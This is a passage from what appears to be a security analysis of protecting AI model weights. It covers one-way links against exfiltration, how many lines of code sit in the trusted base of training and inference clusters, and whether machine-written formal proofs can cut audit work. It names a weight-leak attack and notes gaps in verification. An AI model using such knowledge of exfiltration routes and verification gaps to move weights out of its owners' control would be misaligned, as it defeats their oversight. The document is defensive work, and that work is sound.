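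Ordinary network links work in both directions, so a link that delivers 200 GB of weights in half a second can also carry them out just as fast. In principle, an owner could deliver the weights over a one-way link, because only text and some numbers about it have to travel back, and a separate, much slower connection could carry those. But RDMA as these systems use it waits for the receiver to confirm each write, so the transfer software would need a different protocol.

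This objection is decisive for the nodes inside a reinforcement-learning run but weak for nodes that serve finished models to customers, because those can load new weights by restarting. The simplest approach is to count the reinforcement-learning nodes as part of the training cluster. The draft SL5 standard in effect does this by allowing training and inference in one enclave. Adding vLLM to the cluster's count raises it to at least 3.89 million lines and 28 suppliers, and the ratio of training to inference can no longer fall below 1.

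### Machine-written proofs

Reading time is a poor measure of the work if a machine can prove that code is sound. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude, in a collaboration with Theorem, had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs cover 239 entry points that Google's OSS-Fuzz project already tests with random inputs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). For each entry point, they show that the program exits without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion on any input under 64 MB. The proofs total about 180 million lines, with about 600,000 for a program of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной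 верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Nobody has to read them, because a separate program checks them. The work also found hundreds of bugs that years of random testing had missed.

A proof of this kind reduces how much code an auditor has to read, but the owner still has to trust just as much code, because a program that never crashes can still copy weights to the wrong place. The method works best on parsers, such as safetensors' JSON parser or the image decoders behind some of vLLM's worst flaws. It is least suited to the largest entries in the table, because the proofs assume a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux and don't cover threads, dynamic linking or odd hardware behaviour. PyTorch depends heavily on threads and dynamic linking, and NVIDIA's kernel modules exist to control hardware.

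Size is also still an obstacle to verification. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* treats verifying widely used code of under 200,000 lines as the lower-risk investment, and verifying projects of more than a million lines as a high-risk one. The enclave, at 21,000 lines, is well below the 200,000-line threshold. The kernel's core parts and NVIDIA's modules are each just under a million lines, and PyTorch is over a million.

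Proofs are getting easier to produce, and Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck is now writing the specification and modelling the system correctly. For weights, the specification would have to define a leak precisely enough to rule out the *Wx* attack while still letting the node answer questions. The layers under a proved program also remain in the TCB. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that random testing of a proved version of the zlib compression library found a buffer overflow in the runtime of Lean, the language of the proof.
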